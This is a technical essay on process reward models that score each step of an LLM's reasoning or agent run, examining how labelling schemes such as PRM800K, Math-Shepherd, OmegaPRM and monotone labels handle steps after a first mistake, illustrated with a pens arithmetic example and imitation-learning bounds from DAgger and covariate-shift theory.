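# Reward models that never see recovery from early mistakes

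## What a step judge does, and what recovery asks of it

Language models usually solve mathematics problems and operate websites in steps, and one wrong step can spoil the rest. Developers therefore use other models to score each step. The scores help to pick the best of several answers, steer a search, or reward good steps during training. Many of these scoring models learned from examples whose labels stop at the first mistake, but the models they score now often continue past a mistake and sometimes repair it. The scores may not be reliable for the steps after the first mistake.

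### The parts, and an example

The model that does the reasoning or acting is called the *policy*. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the policy reads the problem and the steps so far, then writes the next step. Later work has largely kept this arrangement. A *trajectory* is one complete run. For an agent, which is a model that acts on a computer or in the physical world, the trajectory also includes what the agent observes after each action. A *prefix* is the part of a trajectory up to and including a given step.

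A *step judge* is any model that scores the steps of a trajectory, including a general-purpose model prompted to do so. A *process reward model*, or PRM, is a step judge trained on step labels. An *outcome reward model*, or ORM, gives one score to the whole trajectory. Uesato and colleagues trained both on grade-school word problems. The ORM learned to predict whether the final answer would match the reference answer, and the PRM learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that a PRM typically works from the problem and the prefix alone. Such a PRM cannot take account of a later correction when it scores a wrong step.

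A small example will serve throughout. A shop has 4 boxes of 12 pens, sells 9 and bags the rest in threes. How many bags does it fill? The policy writes:

1. There are 48 pens.
2. 48 − 9 = 37.
3. 37 does not divide by 3.
4. Recheck: 48 − 9 = 39.
5. That makes 13 bags.

Step 2 is wrong. The prefix that ends at step 1 is *on-track*, meaning it contains no mistake. The prefixes that end at steps 3, 4 and 5 are *post-error*, meaning they continue past a mistake. The term still applies after step 4 corrects the mistake.

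The simplest use of step scores is *best-of-N*, in which the policy produces N complete trajectories and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplied a PRM's probabilities for the individual steps into one score per solution. Choosing the highest-scoring solution solved 78.2% of a representative subset of MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. Search applies the scores to unfinished runs. In beam search, the program keeps K prefixes, has the policy write M possible next steps for each, scores all K × M results and keeps the best K (Park, Greenewald et al., 2025, *Know What You Don't Know*). In training, the scores become rewards. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) added step rewards to the usual reward for a right final answer, and found reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as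 with an ORM.

### Three questions behind one number

A step score of 0.8 can measure any of three things: whether the step is correct, how likely the policy is to succeed from there, or how much progress the step made. The likelihood of success, qₜ, is the chance that the policy ends with a right answer when it continues from the prefix up to step t. Setlur and colleagues define progress as the change in that chance, qₜ − qₜ₋₁.

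*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name PRM for a model that judges the current step, and calls a model that predicts eventual success a value model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also adopts the narrow meaning of PRM, but notes that the literature sometimes uses the name for value-like models. This wider usage is hard to avoid because many PRMs learn from labels that estimate eventual success. However, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that correctness is a property of the step itself. The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution, since a strong policy can still reach the right answer after a bad step and a weak one can fail even after a good step.

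Confusing the three questions does little harm on an on-track prefix, because their answers usually agree. Step 1 of the pens problem is correct, leaves the chance of success high, and moves the solution along. A mistake at this stage usually lowers all three answers. One exception is a step that restates the question, which is correct but makes no progress. Lightman and colleagues let their annotators mark a step as neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes another exception, in which an agent must leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there, so a necessary step takes it away from the target page.

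After a mistake it would not. The chances in this table are invented, for a policy that checks its work fairly often.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any step | – | 0.90 | – |
| 1. 48 pens | Yes | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| 2. 48 − 9 = 37 | No | 0.40 | −0.52 |
| 3. 37 does not divide by 3 | Disputed | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| 4. Recheck: 39 | Yes, on most conventions | 0.97 | +0.27 |
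| 5. 13 bags | Yes, on most conventions | 1.00 | +0.03 |

The chance of success is lower after step 3 than after step 1, even though step 3 makes the most progress of any step in the run. Setlur and colleagues show the effect of this difference in a beam search that can keep only two prefixes. Ranking by chance of success alone keeps a step that lowered its run's chance by 0.05 and drops one that raised its run's chance by 0.20, because the improving run started from a lower chance, as recovering runs nearly always do.

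A 0.40 chance of success after a plain error is plausible. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment with errors planted in the models' reasoning. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on grade-school problems and 81.9% on problems from MATH. Models of the R1 family gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of the grade-school cases without correcting the planted error in the text. So a model can be more likely than not to succeed from a wrong prefix, sometimes without any visible step that a judge could credit for the recovery.

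That leaves the disputed entry in the table. Taken alone, step 3 is true, but it rests on a number that should have been 39. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, has nearly the same case, an x computed as 2 instead of 3, and describes correctness after the first error as "ambiguous or debatable". Several conventions are in use:

- *HumblePRM* (2026) scores each step given the steps before it. In one of its training examples a model wrongly describes a photograph of a baseball team as blurred, then reasons that nobody could name the team from so blurred a picture. The description gets the label false and the reasoning gets the label true. By that rule step 3 is correct.
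- *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, draws a finer line. A later step that only restates the current position can still be correct, while a step that uses the earlier error to advance the argument is not. Step 3 would probably pass. "37 pens make 12 bags with one left over" would fail.
- *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels whole prefixes, and a prefix that is once wrong stays wrong. Steps 3, 4 and 5 all inherit the mistake of step 2.

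The strict rule is defensible as a description, since the text does contain a mistake, but it is useless for deciding whether the policy should continue from step 4. A low score on step 3 may reflect a scoring convention rather than an error by the judge, so showing that a judge misjudges that step requires first defining what the score means. Low scores on steps 4 and 5 are much harder to explain by convention.

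### What counts as recovery

*Recovery* means the steps after a mistake that return the run to a state from which the policy can still do the task properly. In the pens run, the recovery consists of step 3, which exposes the fault, and step 4, which removes it.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, turn the idea into a small piece of probability. After each step the reasoning is either valid or contains an unresolved error. Each step has a "break" probability αₜ, the chance that it turns valid reasoning invalid, and a "repair" probability βₜ, the chance that it resolves or replaces an earlier error. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

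pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ.

Suppose the pens run is valid after step 1, so that p₁ = 1, and a model gives step 2 a break probability of 0.9. Then p₂ = 0.1. If step 3 changes nothing and step 4 has a repair probability of 0.9 and no chance of breaking anything, then p₄ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. The rule that a wrong prefix stays wrong is the special case in which every βₜ is zero. The second term then vanishes and pₜ can never rise, so it stays at or below 0.1 after step 2, however good the later steps are.

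Recovery is harder to judge in agents because their actions change things outside the text. Some mistakes are easy to undo. Xi and colleagues mention an agent that clicks the wrong button and returns with the browser's back button, and this is one reason they say agent actions have no clear-cut correctness. But a run can also look repaired when it is not. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate desktop computers. It counts an agent as recovered only if the screen matches the earlier, intact state and the same later actions would produce the same outcomes as they would from that state. A matching screen is not enough, because a hidden configuration file may have changed. This definition is stricter than it has to be, since a run that finds a sound new route without going back has also recovered. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in a video game, gives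 the agent ten decisions to recover after its first error, and an irreversible failure within that window ends its chance.

An agent can also recover from an error and still fail the task. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) starts physical tasks from a planted error and measures separately whether the model corrects that error and whether it then completes the task without making new ones. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), agents working through graphical interfaces recovered from every observed deviation in 1,301 runs but finished the task in only 408 of them. Recovery was still associated with success. In matched runs, agents succeeded 25.9% of the time when they returned to the path within three decisions and 12.8% of the time when they did not, although some of that difference may be because the errors they recovered from were easier to undo. A judge can therefore be right to score a repair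 highly even if the run later fails for another reason.

### Calibration, and the question in two parts

A judge is *calibrated* if the probabilities of success it gives match how often the prefixes it scores lead to a right answer. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 post-error prefixes a 0.2 chance of success, and 60 of them go on to a right answer. A calibrated judge would have averaged 0.6, so this one is 0.4 too low on average.

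An overall figure can hide such a fault. If we add 300 on-track prefixes from very hard problems that also score 0.2, and 20 of them succeed, the total is 80 successes in 400, exactly 0.2. Expected calibration error, a standard measure, groups predictions by score and averages the gaps between score and success rate. It would be zero on these 400 prefixes, so post-error prefixes need to be measured separately.

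Park and colleagues found that PRMs often overestimate the chance of success, especially for weaker policies and for hard problems unlike those in training. They also observe that best-of-N and beam search depend only on the order of the scores, so inflating every score in the same way doesn't affect their results. But a judge that errs only on prefixes containing a mistake changes how a repaired run ranks against a run that never went wrong.

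The question is therefore whether judges misjudge steps 3 to 5 and, if so, whether missing training data is the cause. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) asked the first part about models that correct themselves. They suspected covariate shift, a mismatch between the prefixes a PRM is trained on and those it scores in use. That explanation is plausible, but a poor score on step 4 does not prove it. Steps after an error may be harder to judge because the judge has to work out which of two conflicting numbers now applies. Or the judge may have learned a rule that a run can never regain credit after an error, in which case more examples labelled by the same rule would not help.

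The answer matters more for models that correct themselves. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of answers from models trained to reason at length, against 3–15% for comparison models. On three of six benchmarks, the long reasoners also reached a right answer after a detected failure more than twice as often as the comparison models. The answer matters even more for agents that act over many steps. As Bang and colleagues stress, early mistakes accumulate and actions leave side effects, so most of a long run may come after its first mistake.

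## How training labels treat the steps after a mistake

How developers label the training data determines whether a PRM has trained on anything like step 4 of the pens run. In the best-known data set, human labellers stopped at the first mistake. Later methods replaced them with programs that can label any step, but these labels often measure something other than whether the step is right.

### PRM800K

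Lightman and colleagues built the PRM800K data set for their PRM and released it in 2023. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and Gan and colleagues still used it in 2026. Labellers saw a problem, its correct final answer and a model's solution, but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route. They marked the steps in order as positive, negative or neutral. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, the model wrote whole solutions beforehand, and labelling ended at the first negative step. A labeller given the pens run would mark step 1 positive and step 2 negative, then move on to another solution.

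The first phase worked differently, but it also produced no labels for steps after a rejected step, because solutions never continued from such a step. Labellers rated several candidate next steps at each point, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if there was no positive. If every candidate was negative, labellers could write a step themselves.

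One of the two reasons Lightman and colleagues gave for stopping the labels at the first mistake was to make a fair comparison between step labels and final-answer labels. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is right. For a wrong solution, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. Labeling later steps would have given step labels a larger advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret.

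The other reason for stopping at the first mistake was to limit the labelling work. When a final answer is hard to check, judging whether a solution is correct already involves looking for its first mistake, so labelling the steps up to that point takes little extra work. Experience with *ProcessBench* supports this concern. Its annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and only had to find the first error. Among the solutions to Omni-MATH competition problems that the benchmark kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the correct solutions but on only 48% of those with an error. Labelling the later steps would also have required them to agree on what "correct" means after an error.

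These were sensible reasons for that experiment. Neither implies that the later steps have nothing to teach a PRM.

The effect on training is easy to see in the usual objective, which Gadetsky and colleagues write out. Let r be the probability that the PRM gives to a label. If the first wrong step is step j, training maximises

log r(step j is wrong) + Σ log r(step t is right), summed over t < j.

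There is no term for any step after j. On the pens run, training adjusts the scores of steps 1 and 2, while the scores of steps 3 to 5 depend on how the model generalises. When the model is used, those untrained scores still count towards the product for ranking complete solutions.

Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions in PRM800K end correctly. The researchers deliberately chose wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. They also retrained the PRM between ten rounds of collection, which partly addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A PRM trained on this data therefore learns from many failed solutions, but only from the steps up to the first mistake.

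A few post-error prefixes probably got into the training data by accident. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, so some must have missed mistakes and continued labelling past them. The labels on those prefixes treat the mistake as correct, so a PRM cannot learn from them what a repair looks like.

Stopping at the first mistake may leave a good part of a typical wrong solution in PRM800K unlabelled. In *ProcessBench*, many of the first errors on the two easier subsets fall within the first four steps, and wrong solutions to MATH problems average 6.8 steps. Those solutions come from different models than PRM800K's, so the pattern may not be the same.

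### Labels from completions

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without human labellers. A second model, the *completer*, finishes the solution N times from a given prefix, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. This is Monte Carlo labelling, which estimates a probability by repeated sampling. The *hard label* for a step is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The *soft label* is the fraction of completions that reach it. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and trained on hard labels, with about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They labelled every step, so the training set includes prefixes that continue past an error.

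The trouble is that after a mistake the label measures the completer's ability to recover. If the completer succeeds from a prefix with probability q, the chance of a positive hard label is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

After step 2 of the pens run, q was 0.40, so the chance that at least one of eight completions reaches the correct answer is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. A plain arithmetic error therefore almost always gets the label "good". Even if the completer recovered only one time in ten, the error would get that label 57% of the time.

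Extra completions make hard labels more likely to mark a mistaken step as correct. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four completions and less accurate with more, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels avoid this problem because more completions only improve the estimate of q, but q is still the completer's chance of success, not the correctness of the step. The 86% figure comes from easy problems and a 2023 completer. A current model that recovers more often should produce hard labels that mark more mistaken steps as correct.

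In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately such labels locate the first error. They had four models label the solutions in *ProcessBench*, using eight completions per step, and compared the first step from which every completion failed with the first error marked by experts. Models tended to place the error too early on problems they seldom solved, because they failed even from a correct prefix. A stronger Qwen model tended to place it too late on problems it usually solved, because its completions corrected the first mistake and did not all fail until after further mistakes. Most of the misplaced labels were off by a few steps.

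Ding and colleagues later built a training set that is even more lenient with recovered runs. They label individual steps only in solutions with wrong answers. If a model usually solves a problem, they mark every step in its solutions with the right answer as correct, without checking. Step 2 of the pens run would be marked correct. This saves a lot of computation, since checking one ten-step solution takes 80 completions. They found few hidden errors in such solutions, but the shortcut becomes riskier as models correct themselves more.

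Xie and colleagues try to remove these false positives. When a completion reaches the right answer, they ask a language model whether any later step openly revises or negates the step being labelled. If one does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. Completions that recompute 48 − 9 therefore no longer count in favour of step 2, while completions from step 4 still count in its favour because nothing after it needs to revise it. In principle, this correctly marks the mistake as wrong and the repair as right, but the check would miss silent recoveries like those of the R1 models described earlier.

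The correction improved agreement with human labels for all seven completers tested. With the smaller of two checking models, it raised F1, which falls when labels accept wrong steps or reject correct ones, by 3.3 to 16.4 points. The largest gain was from 0.521 to 0.685. Larger completers did not always produce better labels. Before the correction, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had an F1 of 0.698, while a general model with 32 billion parameters had 0.549. But the human labels in this test came from PRM800K, where labelling usually ends at the first mistake, so the result is good evidence that the method catches the mistake in step 2 but almost none about its labels for steps 3 to 5.

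Labelling every step also takes many completions, and the best-known way to reduce that number brings back the original gap in labels after the first error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents OmegaPRM, which uses completions to search for the first error. It starts at the midpoint of a solution. If any completion from there succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. It repeats this on the chosen half, narrowing the search each time. For a solution of M steps with k completions at each check, the number of completions grows with k log M instead of kM. The method produced over 1.5 million labels.

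Once OmegaPRM's search finds the first error, it starts further labelling only from positions before that error. It could label the later prefixes by sampling completions from them, but it does not. Luo and colleagues justify this by citing Lightman and colleagues for the view that supervision up to the first incorrect step is "sufficient" to train a PRM. But Lightman and colleagues made a weaker claim, explaining their choice by the fairness of a comparison and the cost of labelling.

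Recovery can also make binary search miss the error. Binary search works if completions can succeed before the error and never after it. On the pens run, if the search checked step 3 first, most completions would succeed, and the search would move on to steps 4 and 5 without ever checking step 2.

### Rules that make a mistake permanent

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses *monotone* labels, which mark every extension of a wrong prefix as wrong too. The paper justifies this by calling the correctness of later steps "ill-defined". Gadetsky and colleagues give much the same reason for using only the position of the first wrong step.

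The defence is somewhat convincing for the disputed step 3 of the pens run, but much less so for step 4. "48 − 9 = 39" is true, follows from step 1, and does not use the 37. Step 5 then divides the correct number by 3. The difficulty comes from building on a false premise, so it ends when the policy drops that premise. The defence therefore justifies leaving out step 3 or labelling it by convention, but not marking steps 4 and 5 wrong.

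The main argument of *The Weakest Link Tells It All* covers only reasoning without self-correction, where the rule does no harm. An appendix notes that a later step may correct an earlier one and sketches a way to handle this. The reasoning is represented as a graph, with an arrow from each statement to whatever the policy derives from it. When the policy retracts a statement, that statement is removed from the graph, and the PRM scores only what remains. After step 4, the graph would contain 48 and 39 but not 37, so the PRM would receive an ordinary solution with no mistake in it.

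This idea is attractive because a PRM trained only on on-track prefixes and first errors could then judge a repaired run, but no experiment has tested it. It also requires deciding which statements the policy has really retracted, which is a large part of why recoveries are hard to judge.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, arrive at permanence by a different route, which they call conditional reward modelling. They define a *wrong state* as one from which the run can no longer produce the right answer. The model estimates h(t), the probability that step t enters a wrong state given that no earlier step has. The probability that the run is still sound after step t is then

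S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

No factor is larger than 1, so S can only stay level or fall. The definition is consistent, because a mistake that the policy later repairs does not count as a wrong state. So when a run ends with the right answer, training lowers h at every step. All five steps of the pens run would count as good, including step 2.

The weakness appears when the model has to score an unfinished run. It sets h(2) from steps 1 and 2 alone, and no later step can revise it. Suppose that 40% of runs with this slip recover, and that in the others the labels put the first wrong state at step 2. Recovered runs then push h(2) down and failed runs push it up. Minimising

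−0.4 log(1 − h) − 0.6 log h

gives h = 0.6, and the remaining term in the training loss, which penalises a high final S on failed runs, can only push it higher. S after step 2 is therefore at most 0.4, which is about right at that point. But it is still at most 0.4 after step 4, when the real chance of success in the earlier table was 0.97.

How much this reduces accuracy in practice is less clear. Gan and colleagues, whose model has separate break and repair probabilities, fixed the repair probability at zero during both training and use. Accuracy fell modestly in all three settings, by 3.3 points in beam search, 2.2 points after reinforcement learning and 0.8 points in best-of-N. Some evidence also suggests that treating mistakes as permanent does not discourage self-correction. When Zhang and colleagues used their scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, phrases such as "let's check"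 became more frequent as accuracy rose. They hardly became more frequent with two other PRMs. Counting phrases is a crude measure of self-correction, though, because a policy can write "let's check" and find nothing.

### The pens run under each rule

The table shows the labels that each rule would give to the five steps. For the rules based on completions, it gives the most likely hard label and the average soft label for eight completions from a completer with the chances of success used earlier. The last row combines two rules that Yang and colleagues studied. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an uncorrected mistake is wrong, and under *error cessation*, a step that corrects a mistake or starts a sound new approach is right.

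| Labelling rule | 1. 48 pens | 2. 48 − 9 = 37 | 3. 37 does not divide by 3 | 4. Recheck: 39 | 5. 13 bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Right | Wrong | No label | No label | No label |
| Completions, hard label | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Completions, soft label | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Hard label, with open corrections removed | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
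| OmegaPRM, first check at step 3 | Not checked | Not checked | Right | Right | Right |
| Monotone prefix labels | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Conditional reward modelling | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Error propagation and cessation | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

The "right" for step 3 in the fourth row assumes that the checking model treats the recheck as a correction of step 2 only. The monotone row follows the rule's definition, but *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trained on final answers alone in its main experiments, so a recovered run like this one would have entered the data as error-free.

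Only the fourth and last rows mark step 2 as wrong and step 4 as right. Ordinary hard labels and conditional reward modelling mark both the mistake and the repair as right, so a PRM cannot learn from this run how the two differ. Soft labels distinguish them when read as chances of success.

The table also links two possible causes of a low score on step 4 to particular labels. A PRM trained on PRM800K had no training labels for such a step, while one trained on monotone labels may be applying its rule as intended.

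Gan and colleagues wanted to check whether their repair probabilities were meaningful, but public data with labels for the steps after a mistake are scarce, so they had Qwen3-32B judge steps and assembled about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. The probabilities were generally higher where the reasoning had returned to a valid state than where it had stayed wrong, though this comparison relies on Qwen3-32B's judgments.

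### Benchmarks with the same gap

The standard benchmark, *ProcessBench*, does not reveal what the training data leave out, because it does not score predictions after the first error. It contains 3,400 solutions, and the task is to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. For most of the PRMs it tests, the evaluation uses the first step that the PRM marks as wrong. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. On the pens run, a PRM that rejected every step from step 2 onwards would therefore score the same as one that rejected step 2 and accepted step 4.

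This choice is deliberate because of the ambiguity described earlier, and the simple task also lets *ProcessBench* compare very different kinds of judge. PRM800K does not solve the problem, because the complete solutions in the second phase of its test set all end at the first mistake. *ProcessBench* could use only 90 complete solutions, all from the first phase, in its comparison of data sets.

Yet many solutions in *ProcessBench* contain an error and still reach the right final answer. By design, half of its solutions have the right final answer, and the experts found an error in 521 of those 1,700. The share with an error rises from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Some of these are presumably recoveries. In others, the error may not have affected the answer, or a second error may have cancelled it. The annotations don't distinguish these cases, because the annotators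 had no reason to keep looking for a correction once they had found the first error.

In the experiment by Gan and colleagues, removing repair from their model lowered the score by 3.3 points in beam search but by only 1.3 points on *ProcessBench*. The smaller drop is consistent with *ProcessBench* ignoring every step after the first error, but the comparison is loose because the two scores are on different scales.

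## The mathematics of judging unfamiliar states

A PRM trained on PRM800K has to score steps 3 to 5 of the pens run without any training on steps that follow a mistake. Engineers who taught machines to drive by imitation had the same problem decades ago, and the theory that grew out of their work shows how much it can hurt performance. Only part of that theory applies to a PRM, because it is about learners that take actions, while a PRM only scores steps.

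### Covariate shift

Suppose a prefix x occurs with probability D(x) in the training data and U(x) in use, and let P(y | x) be the probability that y is the right label for x. *Covariate shift* means that D and U differ while P(y | x) stays the same. If ℓ(x) is the judge's expected loss on prefix x, its average losses are

- in training: L_D = Σ D(x) ℓ(x)
- in use: L_U = Σ U(x) ℓ(x)

The two lines differ only in their weights, so a judge can have a tiny L_D and a large L_U if the prefixes it handles worst are rare in training but common in use.

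*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) splits an imitating robot's loss in the same way, into L_D and the added loss from the shift, L_U − L_D. More data of the same kind helps reduce L_D but may not reduce L_U − L_D.

### The driver who has never left the middle of the road

The standard example is ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a converted van by watching a person drive. Pomerleau noted in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person who keeps to the centre of the road never shows the network how to get back there. The network would eventually drift and encounter views of the road that were missing from its training data.

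He used software to create the missing views, turning each camera image into 14 more, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van had strayed. He then used geometry to calculate the steering direction that would bring it back. The method worked because the right steering direction was easy to compute for each new image. The right answer at step 3 in the pens run is harder to compute.

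Suppose an imitator picks the wrong action with probability e per step on the states that the expert visits, and each of the task's T steps can cost at most 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) show in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the imitator's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²e.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the square. The chance that the first error comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1). If the imitator is lost from then on, it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most

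e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps that each error spoils. If e is 1%, a 20-step task loses 2.0 steps on average and a 40-step task loses 7.2, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

This is a worst case, since it assumes that the imitator never recovers, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to tasks where the extra cost does grow with T². They also saw imitators fail to recover in two video games. In a kart race, an imitator trained only on a human's laps kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator never learned what to do when it was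 already pressed against one, and it often got stuck there.

### DAgger

The solution that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train an imitator on the recorded states and actions.
2. Let the imitator do the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
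4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and retrain on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then keep the imitator that performs best in validation.

The imitator's own mistakes thus determine which states the expert labels. In the kart race, the imitator no longer fell off after 15 rounds. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The model read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter was still intact.

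If J is the expected total cost of a run, DAgger's guarantee is

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant,

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Here ε is the error rate of the best single imitator on the states collected over all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a small number and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. With T = 20, u = 2 and a 1% error rate, uTε is 0.4, while T²e is 4. When one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is itself close to T and the square returns. DAgger can teach recovery only where recovery is possible.

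The guarantee requires a small u and an expert available to label any state the imitator gets into, however odd. Some imitator in the chosen class must also be able to do well on both ordinary and unfamiliar states, or ε will be large.

The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum. Li and Zhang (2022) showed in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* that this assumption matters. If the loss is the plain rate of wrong actions, no method that always picks its imitators from the original class can guarantee that its average gap to the best fixed imitator will shrink to zero.

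The guarantee also covers only average performance. It compares the imitator with the best fixed policy over all the situations collected during training, as Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*. A car could meet that standard by keeping to its lane very well while avoiding collisions poorly.

### A bound for judges

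A reward model doesn't generate the prefixes it scores, but some of them may still be missing from its training data. Call a prefix x *covered* if its probability in training, D(x), is greater than 0, and let p be the share of prefixes in use that are not covered. Let U(x) be the probability of x in use, and let C be the largest value of U(x)/D(x) among covered prefixes. Assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does.

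Split the loss in use into its covered and uncovered parts:

L_U = Σ U(x) ℓ(x) over covered x + Σ U(x) ℓ(x) over uncovered x.

In the first sum, U(x) is at most C × D(x), so the sum is at most C × L_D. In the second, ℓ(x) is at most 1, so the sum is at most p. Therefore

L_U ≤ C × L_D + p.

Better training shrinks the first term but not the second, because a judge that makes no errors on its training data could still be wrong on every prefix the data doesn't cover.

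To see how large p can be, take a policy that has a 5% chance of making its first mistake at each step, in runs of 20 steps that continue whether or not a mistake has occurred. Step t comes after the first mistake with probability 1 − 0.95^(t−1). Averaged over the 20 steps, this is about 36%. Suppose the judge's labels stop at the first mistake, and that it errs on 2% of steps up to and including that mistake and on 50% of the steps after it. Its overall error rate is

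0.64 × 0.02 + 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.19.

A judge that looks 98% accurate on data like its training set is wrong on about one step in five, nearly always on steps after the first mistake.

The bound allows a higher error rate. If the training prefixes come from the same policy and stop at the first mistake, D is a rescaled copy of U on the covered prefixes and C is 0.64. The bound is then 0.64 × 0.02 + 0.36, or about 37%, which is the error rate if the judge gets every later step wrong. C can be much larger when the training solutions come from a different policy. If one kind of on-track prefix is five times as common in use as in training, C is at least 5, and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of 10% on covered prefixes alone.

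The table repeats the calculation for other lengths, with the same 5% chance of a first mistake.

| Steps per run | Share of steps after the first mistake | Judge's error rate (2% before, 50% after) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 7% | 11% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% | 21% |
| 20 | 36% | 19% | 37% |
| 50 | 63% | 32% | 64% |
| 100 | 80% | 40% | 81% |

A better policy has a lower chance p of making its first mistake at each step, but people also give better policies longer tasks. If p is 1% and a run lasts 100 steps, on average about 37% of the steps come after the first mistake.

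The 50% error rate in these examples is an assumption, and the true rate can't be derived mathematically. It could be close to 2% if the judge generalises well. On repairs it could exceed 50%, because a judge that rejects everything after a mistake would reject every repair.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

The most important difference is that when a judge only scores runs, its scores don't affect its later inputs. An imitator that steers wrongly changes its next view of the road, but a wrong score on step 3 of the pens run leaves step 4 unchanged. The number of post-error steps in a run grows roughly with T², from 2.0 in a 10-step run to 7.2 in a 20-step run at the 5% error rate, but the policy's mistakes cause that growth. The judge's own errors add up without compounding. Once the scores guide a search or train the policy, however, the judge's errors affect which prefixes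 it scores next.

A second difference is that a driver at the edge of the road should steer back, whereas the right label after a mistake in reasoning may depend on a convention. Two judges trained on PRM800K could follow different conventions. Judge A checks whether the current step is right, and judge B checks whether every step so far is right. Both accept all the steps before the first mistake and reject the mistake itself, so they agree on every labelled step and have identical training losses. On step 4 of the pens run, A accepts the recheck, while B rejects the prefix because it contains the earlier mistake. The data can't show which judge is wrong, because nobody specified what the label after a mistake should be.

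Covariate shift assumes that P(y | x) stays the same, so it doesn't describe this problem. A small extension of the bound separates the two causes. For 0–1 errors, let d be the share of prefixes in use that are covered but whose training label differs from the label we want. Whenever the judge gives an unwanted answer on a covered prefix, either it departs from the training rule or the rule itself departs from what we want. So

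L_U ≤ C × L_D + p + d.

Labels that stop at the first mistake make p large. Monotone labels can reduce p to zero but make d large. If half of the post-error prefixes in the 20-step example end in a repaired state, and we want a judge to accept those, d is about 0.18. Even with C = 1 and a training error of 2%, the bound is 20%, and a judge that reproduces its labels accurately will come close to it. The overall error rate is nearly the same as in the earlier example. More labelled prefixes from after a mistake would help the judge in that example, but this one needs a different labelling rule.

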